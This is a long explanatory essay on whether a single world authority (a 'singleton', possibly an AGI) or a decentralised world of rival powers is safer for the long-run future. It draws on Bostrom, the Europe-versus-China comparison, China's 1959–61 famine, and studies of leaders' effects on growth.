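# Singleton or decentralised future: is central control of the long-run future safer than distributed, self-correcting processes?

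## What is a singleton, and what is the alternative?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to the long-run future of intelligent life that began on Earth. Some writers think a singleton would be safer because only an authority without rivals could reliably stop arms races and other contests that nobody wins. Others think it safer to keep many independent powers, so that when one goes wrong the others can resist it, outgrow it or offer it a better model. This disagreement is much older than the term. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century that peace requires a universal monarch, and Kant warned in 1795 that a universal despotism would end "in the graveyard of freedom". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*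 (2006) traces this history.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that a singleton would be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton with these powers need not govern well, or even govern much. In a mailing-list post seven years earlier, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a really good definition, but he had already decided that the concept leaves open which goals a singleton pursues. One possible goal he suggested was to let humans and their successors live as they please without coercion.

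Bostrom says a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. A less obvious example is a self-enforcing moral code, such as one that requires its followers to favour each other. Once enough people have adopted the code and can check who complies, holdouts do better by joining, and it may spread to everyone. Although no one is in charge, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society.

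He also counts as a singleton a world in which all advanced cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values. But a singleton must be able to block threats to its supremacy, and people who agree do not necessarily have the power to stop a later dissenter. A world with shared values therefore seems to need something more to be a singleton, such as a readiness to act together against anyone who breaks away.

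A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents with their own aims, as a liberal democratic state does, and those agents or their representatives could decide what it does. A machine singleton might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the rigidity and expansionism that people associate with large bureaucracies. However, Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues point out in the LessWrong wiki entry *Singleton* that diverse forms of organisation would have to stay within strict bounds, and that there would no longer be a choice between ruling systems.

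"World government" is a narrower idea than "singleton". Richard Falk, a scholar of international law whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires at least compulsory settlement of disputes by third parties, general disarmament of states, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership. A universal moral code could be a singleton without the legislature or the leadership. Bostrom calls world government one type of singleton among many, but some world governments would not qualify. He says himself that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach. A weak world government would not be one either. Kant expected laws to lose their force as a government extended its range, until despotism collapsed into anarchy, and a government in that condition could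 not defend its supremacy.

According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which each party pursues its own interest and so helps to produce a result that all of them would have preferred to avoid. He groups republics, machines and moral codes together as singletons because he thinks intelligent species with this ability may develop very differently from those without it.

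### The decentralised alternative

The alternative is a decentralised future, in which several independent powers persist over the long run and none can overrule all the others. Such a world need not be lawless. Hobbes thought that individuals need a sovereign to keep the peace among them, but he did not think that states do, and he considered leagues between states both lawful and profitable "for the time they last". Kant proposed a federation that would secure the freedom of each member state without acquiring the powers of a state itself. More recently, the political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued for a world order based on mutual restraint between its members, without a government above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses these proposals alongside the case for a world state, and they are a fairer comparison for a singleton than a war of all against all.

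Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. Whether the future is centralised therefore depends on which region we consider, and the dispute is mostly about the region that civilisation from Earth could reach.

People who favour decentralisation often fail to distinguish between the existence of many powers, competition between them, and freedom within each, but a world can have some of these without the others. If defence became much easier than attack, every power could hold its territory indefinitely, and a badly run state would have little to fear from conquest by better-run ones. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research institute Forethought on which effects of present events could last, treats such a perpetual balance of power as a serious possibility. That world would have many powers but perhaps not much competition.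 Competition can also exist under a single authority, as it does between firms in one country, and Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a range of societies within itself.

Freedom is also a separate matter. Ten dictatorships that cannot conquer one another would be a decentralised world in which hardly anyone is free. A singleton with the non-coercive goal that Bostrom mentioned in 1998 might leave people freer than most states do now. So an argument for one of these things does not necessarily support the others. For example, if rivalry is what corrects mistakes, that favours having many powers only where they are rivals.

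### Number of powers and ease of revision

Whether a world has one power or many does not determine how open it is to change. Two more terms help explain why. An irreversible decision is one that is impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo later. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its values or its rulers, can no longer be changed, or almost certainly will not be.

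Forethought observes that the word "lock-in" suggests a trap with no exit, which leaves out some of the central cases, where the people in power could change course at any time but never will. Defining lock-in as mere persistence also has problems, because a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust keeps changing. Forethought prefers the definition that Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give in *AGI and Lock-In*. They say a feature becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, with no sharp line between a locked-in feature and one that is merely very likely to last.

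Irreversible decisions and lock-in overlap but are not the same. Burning the only copy of a manuscript is irreversible, but it leaves civilisation's values and rulers as open to change as before. Lock-in can also occur without an irreversible decision, as when a ruling group could rewrite its constitution every year but predictably never does.

We can then place any future on two axes, the number of ultimate decision-makers and how easily their decisions can be revised. Two of the examples below involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can.

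| | Decisions easy to revise | Decisions hard to revise |
|---|---|---|
| **One ultimate decision-maker** | A democratic world republic whose major laws lapse unless voters renew them | A dominant world power whose constitution AGI systems enforce indefinitely |
| **Many ultimate decision-makers** | A voluntary federation of free states, as Kant proposed | Separate states under permanent treaties that AGI systems enforce |

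*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on priorities for the long-run future, recommends explicit reauthorisation clauses for major international laws and treaties. The case of laws that lapse is adapted from that suggestion. The two right-hand cases come from Forethought. A dominant power could give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and put police and military machines under its control. Two countries could do much the same with a treaty, if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty. Many powers would still exist, but on matters the treaty covered they would be as unable to change course as the subjects of a world dictator.

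The line between this last case and a singleton is not fixed. A permanent treaty about one class of weapons leaves its members independent in everything else. But a permanent treaty among all powers that prescribed enough of their conduct would closely resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, and he would call it a singleton. Decentralisation can therefore end without conquest, as powers agree to one treaty clause after another.

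A singleton does not necessarily lock in its values. *What is lock-in?* reports a definition by Riedel in which values are locked in when an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time. A world republic whose values kept changing would be a singleton, but it would not meet this definition of lock-in.

### What "safer" can mean

A future can be safer in the sense that it carries a lower chance of irreversible disaster, usually called existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) counts a risk as existential if it could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could drastically and permanently ruin its prospects of developing well. Intelligent life could therefore survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. One of his examples of permanent stagnation is a stable global regime that blocks further technological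 change, so a singleton might itself be an existential catastrophe even if it prevented all others. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

"Safer" can also mean better in expectation, which is measured by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Like maxipok, this measure accounts for catastrophes, but it also includes losses that are permanent but not drastic.

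*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which the two measures disagree. Suppose advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, leaving the world as it is has an expected value of 0.99 × 100, or 99. The world government gives a certain 95, so it is worse by the second measure even though it is safer by the first.

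The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts in order to show where the disagreement comes from. Write *P* for the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* for the expected value of the future if it is avoided, with the subscript *x* for the action and *b* for the baseline of doing nothing in particular. The change in expected value is

$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

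The first term is the gain from lower risk, here 0.01 × 100, or 1. The second is the change in how good a surviving future is, 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The total is −4, but only the first term counts under maxipok.

The answer depends on the numbers, so this isn't an argument against singletons in general. With a 5% permanent loss, the world government breaks even if it removes a 5% extinction risk, and is ahead by 95 to 80 if it removes a 20% risk. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, though they relied heavily on subjective judgement. If a world government only halved a risk of that size, with the same 5% loss, it would still be the better option, barely at 10% and comfortably at 20%. Nobody has a good estimate of either the loss or the reduction in risk.

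People disagree about how often the two measures conflict. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same argument, replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave a future less than 10% as good as it might have been. Losses on that scale would count as existential catastrophes, and would be bad by both measures. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that does not. The choice of measure makes little difference if the typical bad singleton is a disaster, but a great deal if it is only mildly, though permanently, disappointing. In that case, anyone who calls a singleton safer has to say by which measure.

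### The singleton hypothesis

Whether a singleton will arise is a separate question from whether one would be good. The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one. Bostrom thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but calls it an open question.

Bostrom notes that human beings have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence could make a singleton easier to establish or maintain, although cryptography might hinder the kinds that depend on strong central control. A single agency might also gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and use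 it to stop others from catching up. Or support might build gradually as coordination problems became more pressing, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations followed the two world wars. Bostrom adds that a singleton, once established, might be permanently stable.

The historical argument seems the weakest of these. A trend towards larger units could stop at five units or at two, and neither the League nor the United Nations ever held the powers that define a singleton. The argument from technology is more interesting, partly because people who accept its premise draw opposite conclusions from it. The political theorist Alexander Wendt holds that a world state is inevitable, partly on the basis of Deudney's earlier argument that destructive technology has made states as vulnerable to each other as individuals are without a government. According to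 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Deudney now regards a world state as impractical and looks to mutual restraint instead. Shared vulnerability gives states a reason to accept some limits, but it does not settle whether a supreme authority has to impose them.

The hypothesis is also more plausible because it is broad. It sets no date, and a converged set of values or a universal moral code would make it true, just as a world empire would. Someone could accept it and still think world government very unlikely.

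Bostrom thinks a singleton is likely, but he doesn't treat that as a reason to think it would be good. He says a singleton could end dangerous arms races, prevent a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone wanted, protect against a small group that seizes a decisive technological advantage, and control evolutionary pressures that might otherwise lead to a dystopia. But he also says that if a singleton goes bad "a whole civilization goes bad", with no flourishing rivals left to overtake it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers. A singleton might also bring layers of costly bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start the kind of war it was supposed to prevent.

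## How do rival societies correct one another's mistakes, and how well has it worked?

When one society among many goes badly wrong, its neighbours limit the damage, often without meaning to. Bostrom lists five ways this happens. Rivals may overtake a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, or they may invade it or intervene in its affairs. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific progress from elsewhere may eventually reach it, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, so it could not be corrected in any of these ways.

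These channels differ in how well they correct errors, which means noticing a harmful policy, institution or value and replacing it. When rivals overtake a failing state, it governs a smaller share of the world's people and wealth, but it doesn't itself change. Emigration rescues those who leave and may frighten a government into reform, but it may equally rid the government of its critics. Foreign technology can make a bad regime more bearable or better armed. Invasion replaces institutions, but winning a war is weak evidence that the victor governs well. Following another society's example comes closest to correction, because people can adopt the parts of a foreign system that work and leave the rest. This requires people inside the failing state who can find out how others live and have the power to act on what they learn.

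A determined government can block most of these channels. North Korea has for decades kept its people from leaving or learning much about the outside world, even though it borders a far richer country that speaks the same language. Its nuclear weapons deter invasion. Only relative decline, among Bostrom's five channels, still works reliably there, and it does not help North Koreans themselves.

### Prices and the replacement of firms

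Economists have described a faster version of this process inside markets. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no single mind holds the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is spread across millions of people. Much of it is tacit, meaning that they couldn't easily explain it to a planner, but prices let them act on it anyway. When a mine floods, the price of its metal rises, and manufacturers far away use less of it without hearing of the flood. Prices also expose mistakes, since a firm that uses up more value than it produces loses money. Joseph Schumpeter described in 1942 how innovators capture the profits and replace firms that stagnate.

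In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper on governing the far future, Goldstein and Salib argue that these arguments will still hold after advanced AI and the settlement of space. The obvious objection is that a sufficiently capable AI could plan an economy centrally. They concede that computers have made information easier to combine and that AI will make it easier still. But a planner must first get the tacit knowledge out of people's heads, which markets do by offering people many goods at many prices and letting them choose. They also cite Hayek's stronger claim, from 1968, that some of this knowledge doesn't exist until a person faces a price and makes a choice. If so, an AI planner couldn't collect that knowledge before people made those choices.

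Even a planner with all the information might have little to add, an argument Goldstein and Salib base on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Under certain conditions, competitive markets reach a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Society can also reach any efficient outcome it prefers by redistributing wealth at the start and then letting people trade. Under those conditions, a perfect planner could match the market, and might cost less to run, but could not make everyone better off than the market would.

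The conditions are demanding, so most of the argument is about whether the future will violate them more than the present does. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make it easier to verify quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. People who live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future. Most harms to third parties are local, like the risk a driver imposes on other road users. They might grow with population if each one reached everybody. Scientific discoveries do reach everybody, and the cost per head of funding them falls as the population rises.

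One worry about space is that whoever arrives first will keep enormous resources indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners seldom stay dominant. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge initial advantages, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, because trade moves resources towards those who can use them best and hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that trade itself could end. If two parties each want as much of the universe as possible, value every additional part equally and don't mind waiting, then any exchange of territory that benefits one must harm the other. *Liberalism Forever* answers that they could still gain from specialising. One civilisation might work on propulsion while another works on converting matter into computers. Trading the results would let both reach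 and use more of the universe, some of which moves out of reach every year as space expands.

The point about tacit knowledge seems sound for now, though an AI that watched what people do all day might learn much of it without prices. The argument about concentration is weaker. Goldstein and Salib mention the United States government's breakup of Standard Oil as a remedy that democracies can use. But a company or state that seized most of the solar system might have no government above it with the power to break it up, or to tax it and transfer its wealth to others.

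Hayek and Schumpeter therefore make a case for dispersed decisions rather than for many sovereign powers. A singleton could leave production to markets, as most states do, and keep the benefits the two describe. But if it later abolished those markets, its subjects, unlike a state's, would have no foreign economy in which to see what they had lost, and Bostrom's channels matter again in that case.

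The comparison between firms and states is also loose, because competition between states can correct mistakes but does so much more slowly and violently. When a firm goes bankrupt, its workers and machines usually move to other firms, and the law keeps the process peaceful. A failing state can survive for generations, and its collapse may kill a large part of its population.

### What correction needs

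Rival societies can correct one another's mistakes only if they differ, since comparing identical societies reveals nothing. They must also choose independently enough that one error doesn't reach them all. At least one society has to survive in good enough condition to offer a refuge or a model. Others then have to be able to see how it fared and work out which of its institutions were responsible for its success. All of this has to happen before the mistake becomes irreversible.

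Independence is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose there are ten societies, and each has a probability of 0.2 of adopting some ruinous institution. If they choose independently, the probability that all ten adopt it is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about once in ten million cases. If all ten copy a single source, which itself has a probability of 0.2 of being wrong, they all adopt the institution with probability 0.2. This is an example of correlated failure, in which many units fail at once because they share the same cause of error. Ten governments that copy one source have the same chance of universal failure as a singleton that makes the choice once.

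On average, two of the ten societies go wrong, whether they choose independently or all copy one another. At least one society adopts the institution in about 89% of independent cases, against 20% when they all copy, but independence usually leaves most societies healthy. Six or more independent societies go wrong together in only about 0.6% of cases, so there is nearly always a healthy society left to copy, flee to or be overtaken by. If nobody ever learned from the survivors, and the harms added up, independence and copying would be equally bad on average.

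Real societies fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten follow the same fashion and a 95% chance that they choose independently. The chance that all ten fail is then about 0.05 × 0.2, or 1%, which is nearly a hundred thousand times higher than if they were fully independent. So the argument that a decentralised world is safe because many societies would have to fail at once needs more than a count of societies. It also needs evidence of how independent they are.

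Imitation makes the problem harder because it spreads mistakes as well as corrections. It corrects mistakes when societies wait for the results of an experiment before copying it, but when they copy an idea because it is fashionable or a powerful ally recommends it, they lose the variety that would have revealed the error. An institution whose harm takes thirty years to appear could have spread everywhere by then. The arithmetic also holds only if a failing society doesn't take the others down with it, and in some catastrophes it would.

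### Divided Europe and unified China

The best-known historical test of these ideas compares Europe, which has been politically fragmented since the fall of Rome, with China, which was usually one empire. Since Montesquieu, writers have attributed Europe's success to its divisions. But China was the more developed of the two for much of history, so unity cannot simply have been a disadvantage. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) try to explain both Europe's success and China's long lead.

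China and Europe are similar in size, but Europe was divided among many more states. Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 years, and fewer than 80 states ever ruled all or part of China. Europe had 37 states in the year 600, 61 in 900 and 114 by 1300.

Their explanation is a model in which a continent is a line, with invaders at one end or at both. A government pays for an army whose strength fades with distance from the capital, and its subjects revolt if it leaves too much of the land unprotected. Write *y* for the tax revenue of the whole continent and *c(M)* for the cost of an army of size *M*. If one empire rules, its net revenue is

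$$V_e = y - c(M_e)$$

If two states divide the line, and the left one holds a share *b*, their net revenues are

$$V_l = by - c(M_l), \qquad V_r = (1-b)y - c(M_r)$$

The border *b* depends on the two armies, so each state arms itself to push the border towards the other, even with no outside enemy. With invaders at only one end, the empire always does better than the two states combined, because it could use the army and capital of the state that faces the invaders and save the cost of the other army. With severe threats at both ends, and armies that weaken quickly with distance, the empire does worse, because it has to defend two distant frontiers from one centre, while each smaller state can keep its forces near its own frontier.

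Invaders reached China mainly from the steppe to its north, but they reached Europe from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Ko and colleagues tested the Chinese half of the explanation statistically and found that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run increase of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that China was unified. China averaged 2.5 such attacks per decade. The researchers couldn't run the same test for Europe because counts of European states are available only once per century.

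The model implies that division is expensive in ordinary years. In 1750 European governments took an average of 58 grams of silver per head in tax, equal to 27% of the cost of bare subsistence, while the Chinese government took 11.8 grams, or 6%. Ko and colleagues describe the gap as roughly fourfold, though their silver figures for 1750 put it closer to fivefold. Europe's higher taxes were part of the cost of rivalry. Chinese subjects kept more of what they produced, so the population grew faster in peacetime.

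Wars were also more frequent in Europe than in China, but some Chinese wars were far deadlier because they brought down an entire empire or nearly did. Before 1750, Europe had two recorded wars with more than five million deaths, and China had five. The Thirty Years War was the only European war that matched the worst Chinese ones. Ko and colleagues warn that all such figures are highly speculative and rely on them only for orders of magnitude. They attribute most of the deaths to disease and pressure on food supplies.

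Population records support the same conclusion. During the Mongol invasions, between 1223 and 1292, China lost about 30 million people, roughly a third of its population. The fall of the Yuan dynasty in the following century may have reduced the population by up to another quarter. After Rome, Europe as a whole had only one comparable collapse, the Black Death. On this evidence, rivalry burdened Europeans with taxes and small wars every year, but it usually kept a disaster in one kingdom from becoming a disaster everywhere.

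Ko and colleagues also conjecture that China may have lost technical knowledge each time its population collapsed, while Europe accumulated it gradually until industrial growth began. They reason that before printed and stored records became plentiful, most technical knowledge was kept in people's heads, so it grew slowly as population rose and disappeared quickly when population fell.

This comparison is weakened because the steppe could explain both China's unity and its population swings. Six of the seven great waves of nomadic invasion since the first century involved China, and two involved Europe. If the nomads both unified China and killed a large share of its people, its violent population swings may owe more to its location than to how it was governed. The timing gives a little evidence that government mattered. Population was about equally variable in the two regions while both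 had empires, before 400, and while both were fragmented, from 400 to 600. The difference appeared only after China reunified and Europe did not. The historian Walter Scheidel, whom Ko and colleagues cite, also draws a parallel between the rise of Rome and that of China's first empire, so the two regions did not start out on different paths. But this is a sample of two, and the early population figures are poor.

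Surviving a shock is also different from correcting a mistake, and the usual evidence for correction is about ideas. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, quoted by Ko and colleagues, writes that many of Europe's most influential and innovative intellectuals took advantage of the competitive system of states. John Locke, for example, spent most of the 1680s in the Dutch Republic, beyond the reach of the English crown. Jared Diamond, a geographer, says that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation", while Europe had dozens or hundreds of competing centres. This is Bostrom's emigration channel, and it plausibly mattered.

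It's hard to say how much rivalry contributed to Europe's rise. In a model by the economist Nils-Petter Lagerlöf, which the same paper cites, rivalry gives rulers more reason to innovate, but a unified country spreads each innovation over more people. Other writers credit late marriage, the prestige of merchants and inventors, or the higher wages that followed the Black Death. Europe's lead over China still gives some support to the claim that rivals correct one another.

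### China's famine of 1959–61

China's Great Famine shows more directly what happens when a central authority cannot find out that it has made a mistake. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in rural China from 1959 to 1961, more than in any other famine on record. The Chinese government blamed bad weather, and later research added a fall in production and excessive grain collection by the state. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that these explanations were incomplete. Even after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to avoid mass starvation, but millions starved because too little of it was left where they lived.

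They also found that rural death rates in these years were higher in regions that grew more food per head. In ordinary years, and in most famines, one would expect those regions to suffer less.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the state collected grain. Officials set each region's quota in advance from past harvests, taking a larger share from regions they expected to produce more. Poor communications and political tension prevented them from adjusting the quotas when the harvest came in. An invented example shows how this could cause famine in the most productive regions. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and the state expects A to produce 300 kilograms of grain per head and B 200. It plans to leave 180 in each, so it sets quotas of 120 and 20. The harvest then falls by a fifth in both, to 240 in A and 160 in B, but the quotas stay the same, leaving A with 120 and B with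 140. If people need 125 to survive, people in A starve and people in B do not, even though A grew 50% more per head and the two regions together kept enough for everyone.

Everything that might have corrected the error from below was illegal or absent. The state had banned private grain stores and private trade. It barred peasants from migrating, so most could eat only what their collective gave out. Prices did not rise in regions short of grain to attract it from regions with more. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution about an earlier version of the study, explicitly connects this with Hayek.

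Official statistics from this period are unreliable because local leaders exaggerated their harvests. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated production from weather, soil and other data that nobody was known to have falsified. Their results also held when they checked the pattern of deaths against the number of people born around the famine years who were still alive in each county in 1990. They estimate roughly that inflexible collection accounts for 32–43% of the deaths, or between 5 and 19 million people. Most of the deaths would then have other causes, including the political campaigns of the Great Leap Forward, the government's drive for rapid industrialisation.

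The famine is good evidence that central control can turn a poor harvest into a catastrophe, but not that markets prevent famine. Meng and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's finding that people starved in Bengal in 1943 partly because rural labourers could not afford food from regions that had a surplus. But they also note that more than 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths occurred in economies without markets.

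China's famine is also a discouraging case for anyone who relies on rival societies to correct mistakes. China had neighbours with different systems, yet the famine lasted three years. The Soviet Union had collectivised its farms a generation earlier, and up to 6.5 million people died in the famine that followed in 1932–33. Soviet officials hid this failure by denying the famine at the time, and China later collectivised on a broadly Soviet pattern. North Korea, another centrally planned economy, had a famine in the 1990s that may have killed a tenth of its population. Although these were separate states, their choices were not independent.

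### Does one ruler mean wider swings?

If nobody can overrule a leader, both good and bad leaders should have larger effects. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked for this in economic growth. They studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Recessions often cause leaders to lose office, so simply comparing growth under different leaders would not show whether the leaders caused the difference. The timing of deaths from illness or accidents doesn't depend on the economy, so any unusual change in growth probably came from the change of leader.

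They then calculated a ratio, *J*, that compares the squared changes in growth around these deaths with what ordinary fluctuations in the same countries would produce. If leaders made no difference, *J* would be about 1. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better is

$$\theta = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{T}}$$

where *σ* is the usual variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the five-year window. For all leaders *J* was 1.312, which gives an effect of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats it was 1.621, which gives about 2.1. A difference of 2.1 points sustained for ten years leaves an economy about 23% larger. In democracies, Jones and Olken could detect no effect at all.

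Across all 57 leaders' deaths, growth was about as likely to fall as to rise, and the average change was almost exactly zero. But some individual changes were large. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986. In these data, autocracy appears to produce a wider spread of results, with no clear advantage or disadvantage on average.

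Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but they had only a few dozen deaths of democratic leaders to study and could easily have missed a small one. Autocracies also differ from democracies in other ways, so their leaders' greater freedom may not fully explain the result. Still, the effects were stronger among autocrats who had no legislature or political parties to contend with. There was no effect in the poorest countries, perhaps because governments there are too weak to do much good or harm.

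Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried instead to identify which individual leaders were good or bad for growth. They agree that the quality of leaders varies more in autocracies, but growth there is also much noisier, which makes the good leaders hard to pick out. Of about 650 leaders who held office for at least three years, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero, and autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among them.

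Average growth during a leader's time in office turned out to be a nearly worthless measure of the leader's contribution. In simulations with realistic amounts of noise, its root mean squared error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for assuming that every leader was exactly average and 1.3 for the best method Easterly and Pennings could devise. The error is so large because annual growth in their simulations has a random component with a standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging over a typical six-year term still leaves about 2 points of luck, which is more than the differences between leaders. Reducing the luck to half the size of those differences would take over forty years in office.

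Correction by example needs a visible result. If economists with sixty years of data can't tell which leaders helped, a neighbouring government that copies last decade's fastest-growing country will often be copying one that was just lucky. Very large failures, such as Mozambique's economy shrinking by nearly 8% a year, are easy to see without a statistical model. Rival societies may therefore be fairly good at rejecting disasters but poor at telling a good institution from a mediocre one. Elections have a similar bias within a single state, since voters can throw out a government that has plainly failed without knowing which policy would have been best.

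Among many independent states, a wide spread of good and bad autocrats does harm, but it also produces variety, and other states can learn from the extremes. In a singleton under one unconstrained ruler, everyone's future depends on how good or bad that ruler turns out to be. Outcomes might vary less if the ruler faced a legislature and rival parties, provided the pattern in present-day states carried over to a government with no foreign rivals.

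### Empires with outsiders

Every past empire had somebody beyond its borders, so the historical evidence offers no comparison between a world with outsiders and one without. Rome had Persia and the Germanic peoples. China had the steppe nomads, who could retreat across the grasslands after a defeat. Russia's expansion into Central Asia in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries cut off that escape, but by then Russia itself was China's neighbour.

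This doesn't clearly favour either side. The largest Chinese collapses that Ko and colleagues describe all involved peoples from the steppe or, in the case of the An Lushan rebellion, a general of nomadic origin. A world government would have no outside neighbours, so it might enjoy the low taxes and long peace of a unified China without the invasions that repeatedly ended them. Much of the evidence that central rule is fragile would not apply to it, though it could still collapse from within.

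Imperial China is also a poor model for a singleton that controls daily life, because a government that collects only 6% of bare subsistence in tax cannot supervise every village. Mao's government came closer to such control, and the famine is probably a better guide to the harm a planned singleton could do by accident. But when Mao's successors turned towards markets after 1978, they could still see how market economies elsewhere had fared, buy their machinery and sell to their customers. We can't tell from the growth figures how much of China's recovery depended on this. A world state that made the same mistake would have to discover the alternative from its own history or from whatever experiments it allowed.

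Rivalry, too, may not work in the future as it did in the past. European states could fight one another for centuries because their weapons left most of the continent intact. The protection that Europeans gained from rivalry was worth the taxes and small wars only as long as a war in one place could not destroy everyone.

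## Does competition favour what is good, or only what spreads?

A society can fail because it is bad at achieving its aims. China's planners did not want a famine, but their grain quotas helped to cause one. Rivals tend to overtake a society that makes such errors, and its neighbours have reason to avoid its methods. But a society can also be very good at achieving the wrong aims. If a state abolished leisure and made its people work every waking hour, it might well become richer and better armed than its neighbours. Competition favours aims that make a society stronger, even if they are bad, so it discourages bad aims only when they make a society weaker.

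Competition works through selection, the growth of some types at the expense of others because they survive, spread or earn more. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how selection may have spread farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond has called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it. Most people alive today are richer and healthier than any forager, so the change looks better now than it did for several thousand years, but nothing about selection guaranteed that improvement.

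### Bostrom's case for controlling evolution

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, worries that selection could do to minds what it did to foragers. Evolution has produced ever more complex and capable creatures, and it is tempting to expect more of the same. Bostrom replies that the record would look good to us in any case. If life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, only the inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would be around to admire their history. And even a reliable trend towards complexity could continue while everything we value disappeared. His argument has roughly four steps:

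1. Future minds will be able to copy and redesign themselves, so some types will multiply much faster than others.
2. The traits that make life worth living will be a handicap in this competition.
3. Types without those traits will arise, and nobody can prevent all of them from arising.
4. Any power that protects the valuable traits at home will lose ground to rivals that do not.

If all four hold, only a singleton could keep these traits from dwindling, because only a singleton has no rivals.

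Bostrom illustrates the handicap with uploads, which are human minds that run as software after a detailed scan of the brain. In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads copy themselves freely and learn to trade separate mental abilities. An upload that needs to do accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill. Others rent language, and eventually the ability to make decisions about their own lives. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking slowly lose out to more efficient competitors. The resulting society could be rich and far cleverer than ours but contain no conscious beings. It troubles Bostrom that nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth, though he has no objection to machines replacing biological humans.

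In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but selection has removed humour, love, games, art and everything else that people enjoy for its own sake. They do only repetitive work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom calls agents who keep both consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic".

Bostrom argues that love and play could become handicaps, even though evolution gave us both, because our tastes suit an environment that has gone. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. People have few children and take years to raise them, so the economy has outgrown the population and incomes are high. Uploads could double their numbers in days, and a government that promised each of them a minimum income would soon be bankrupt. Settling space would not help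 for long, because the resources within reach grow only polynomially even at the speed of light, while a population can grow exponentially.

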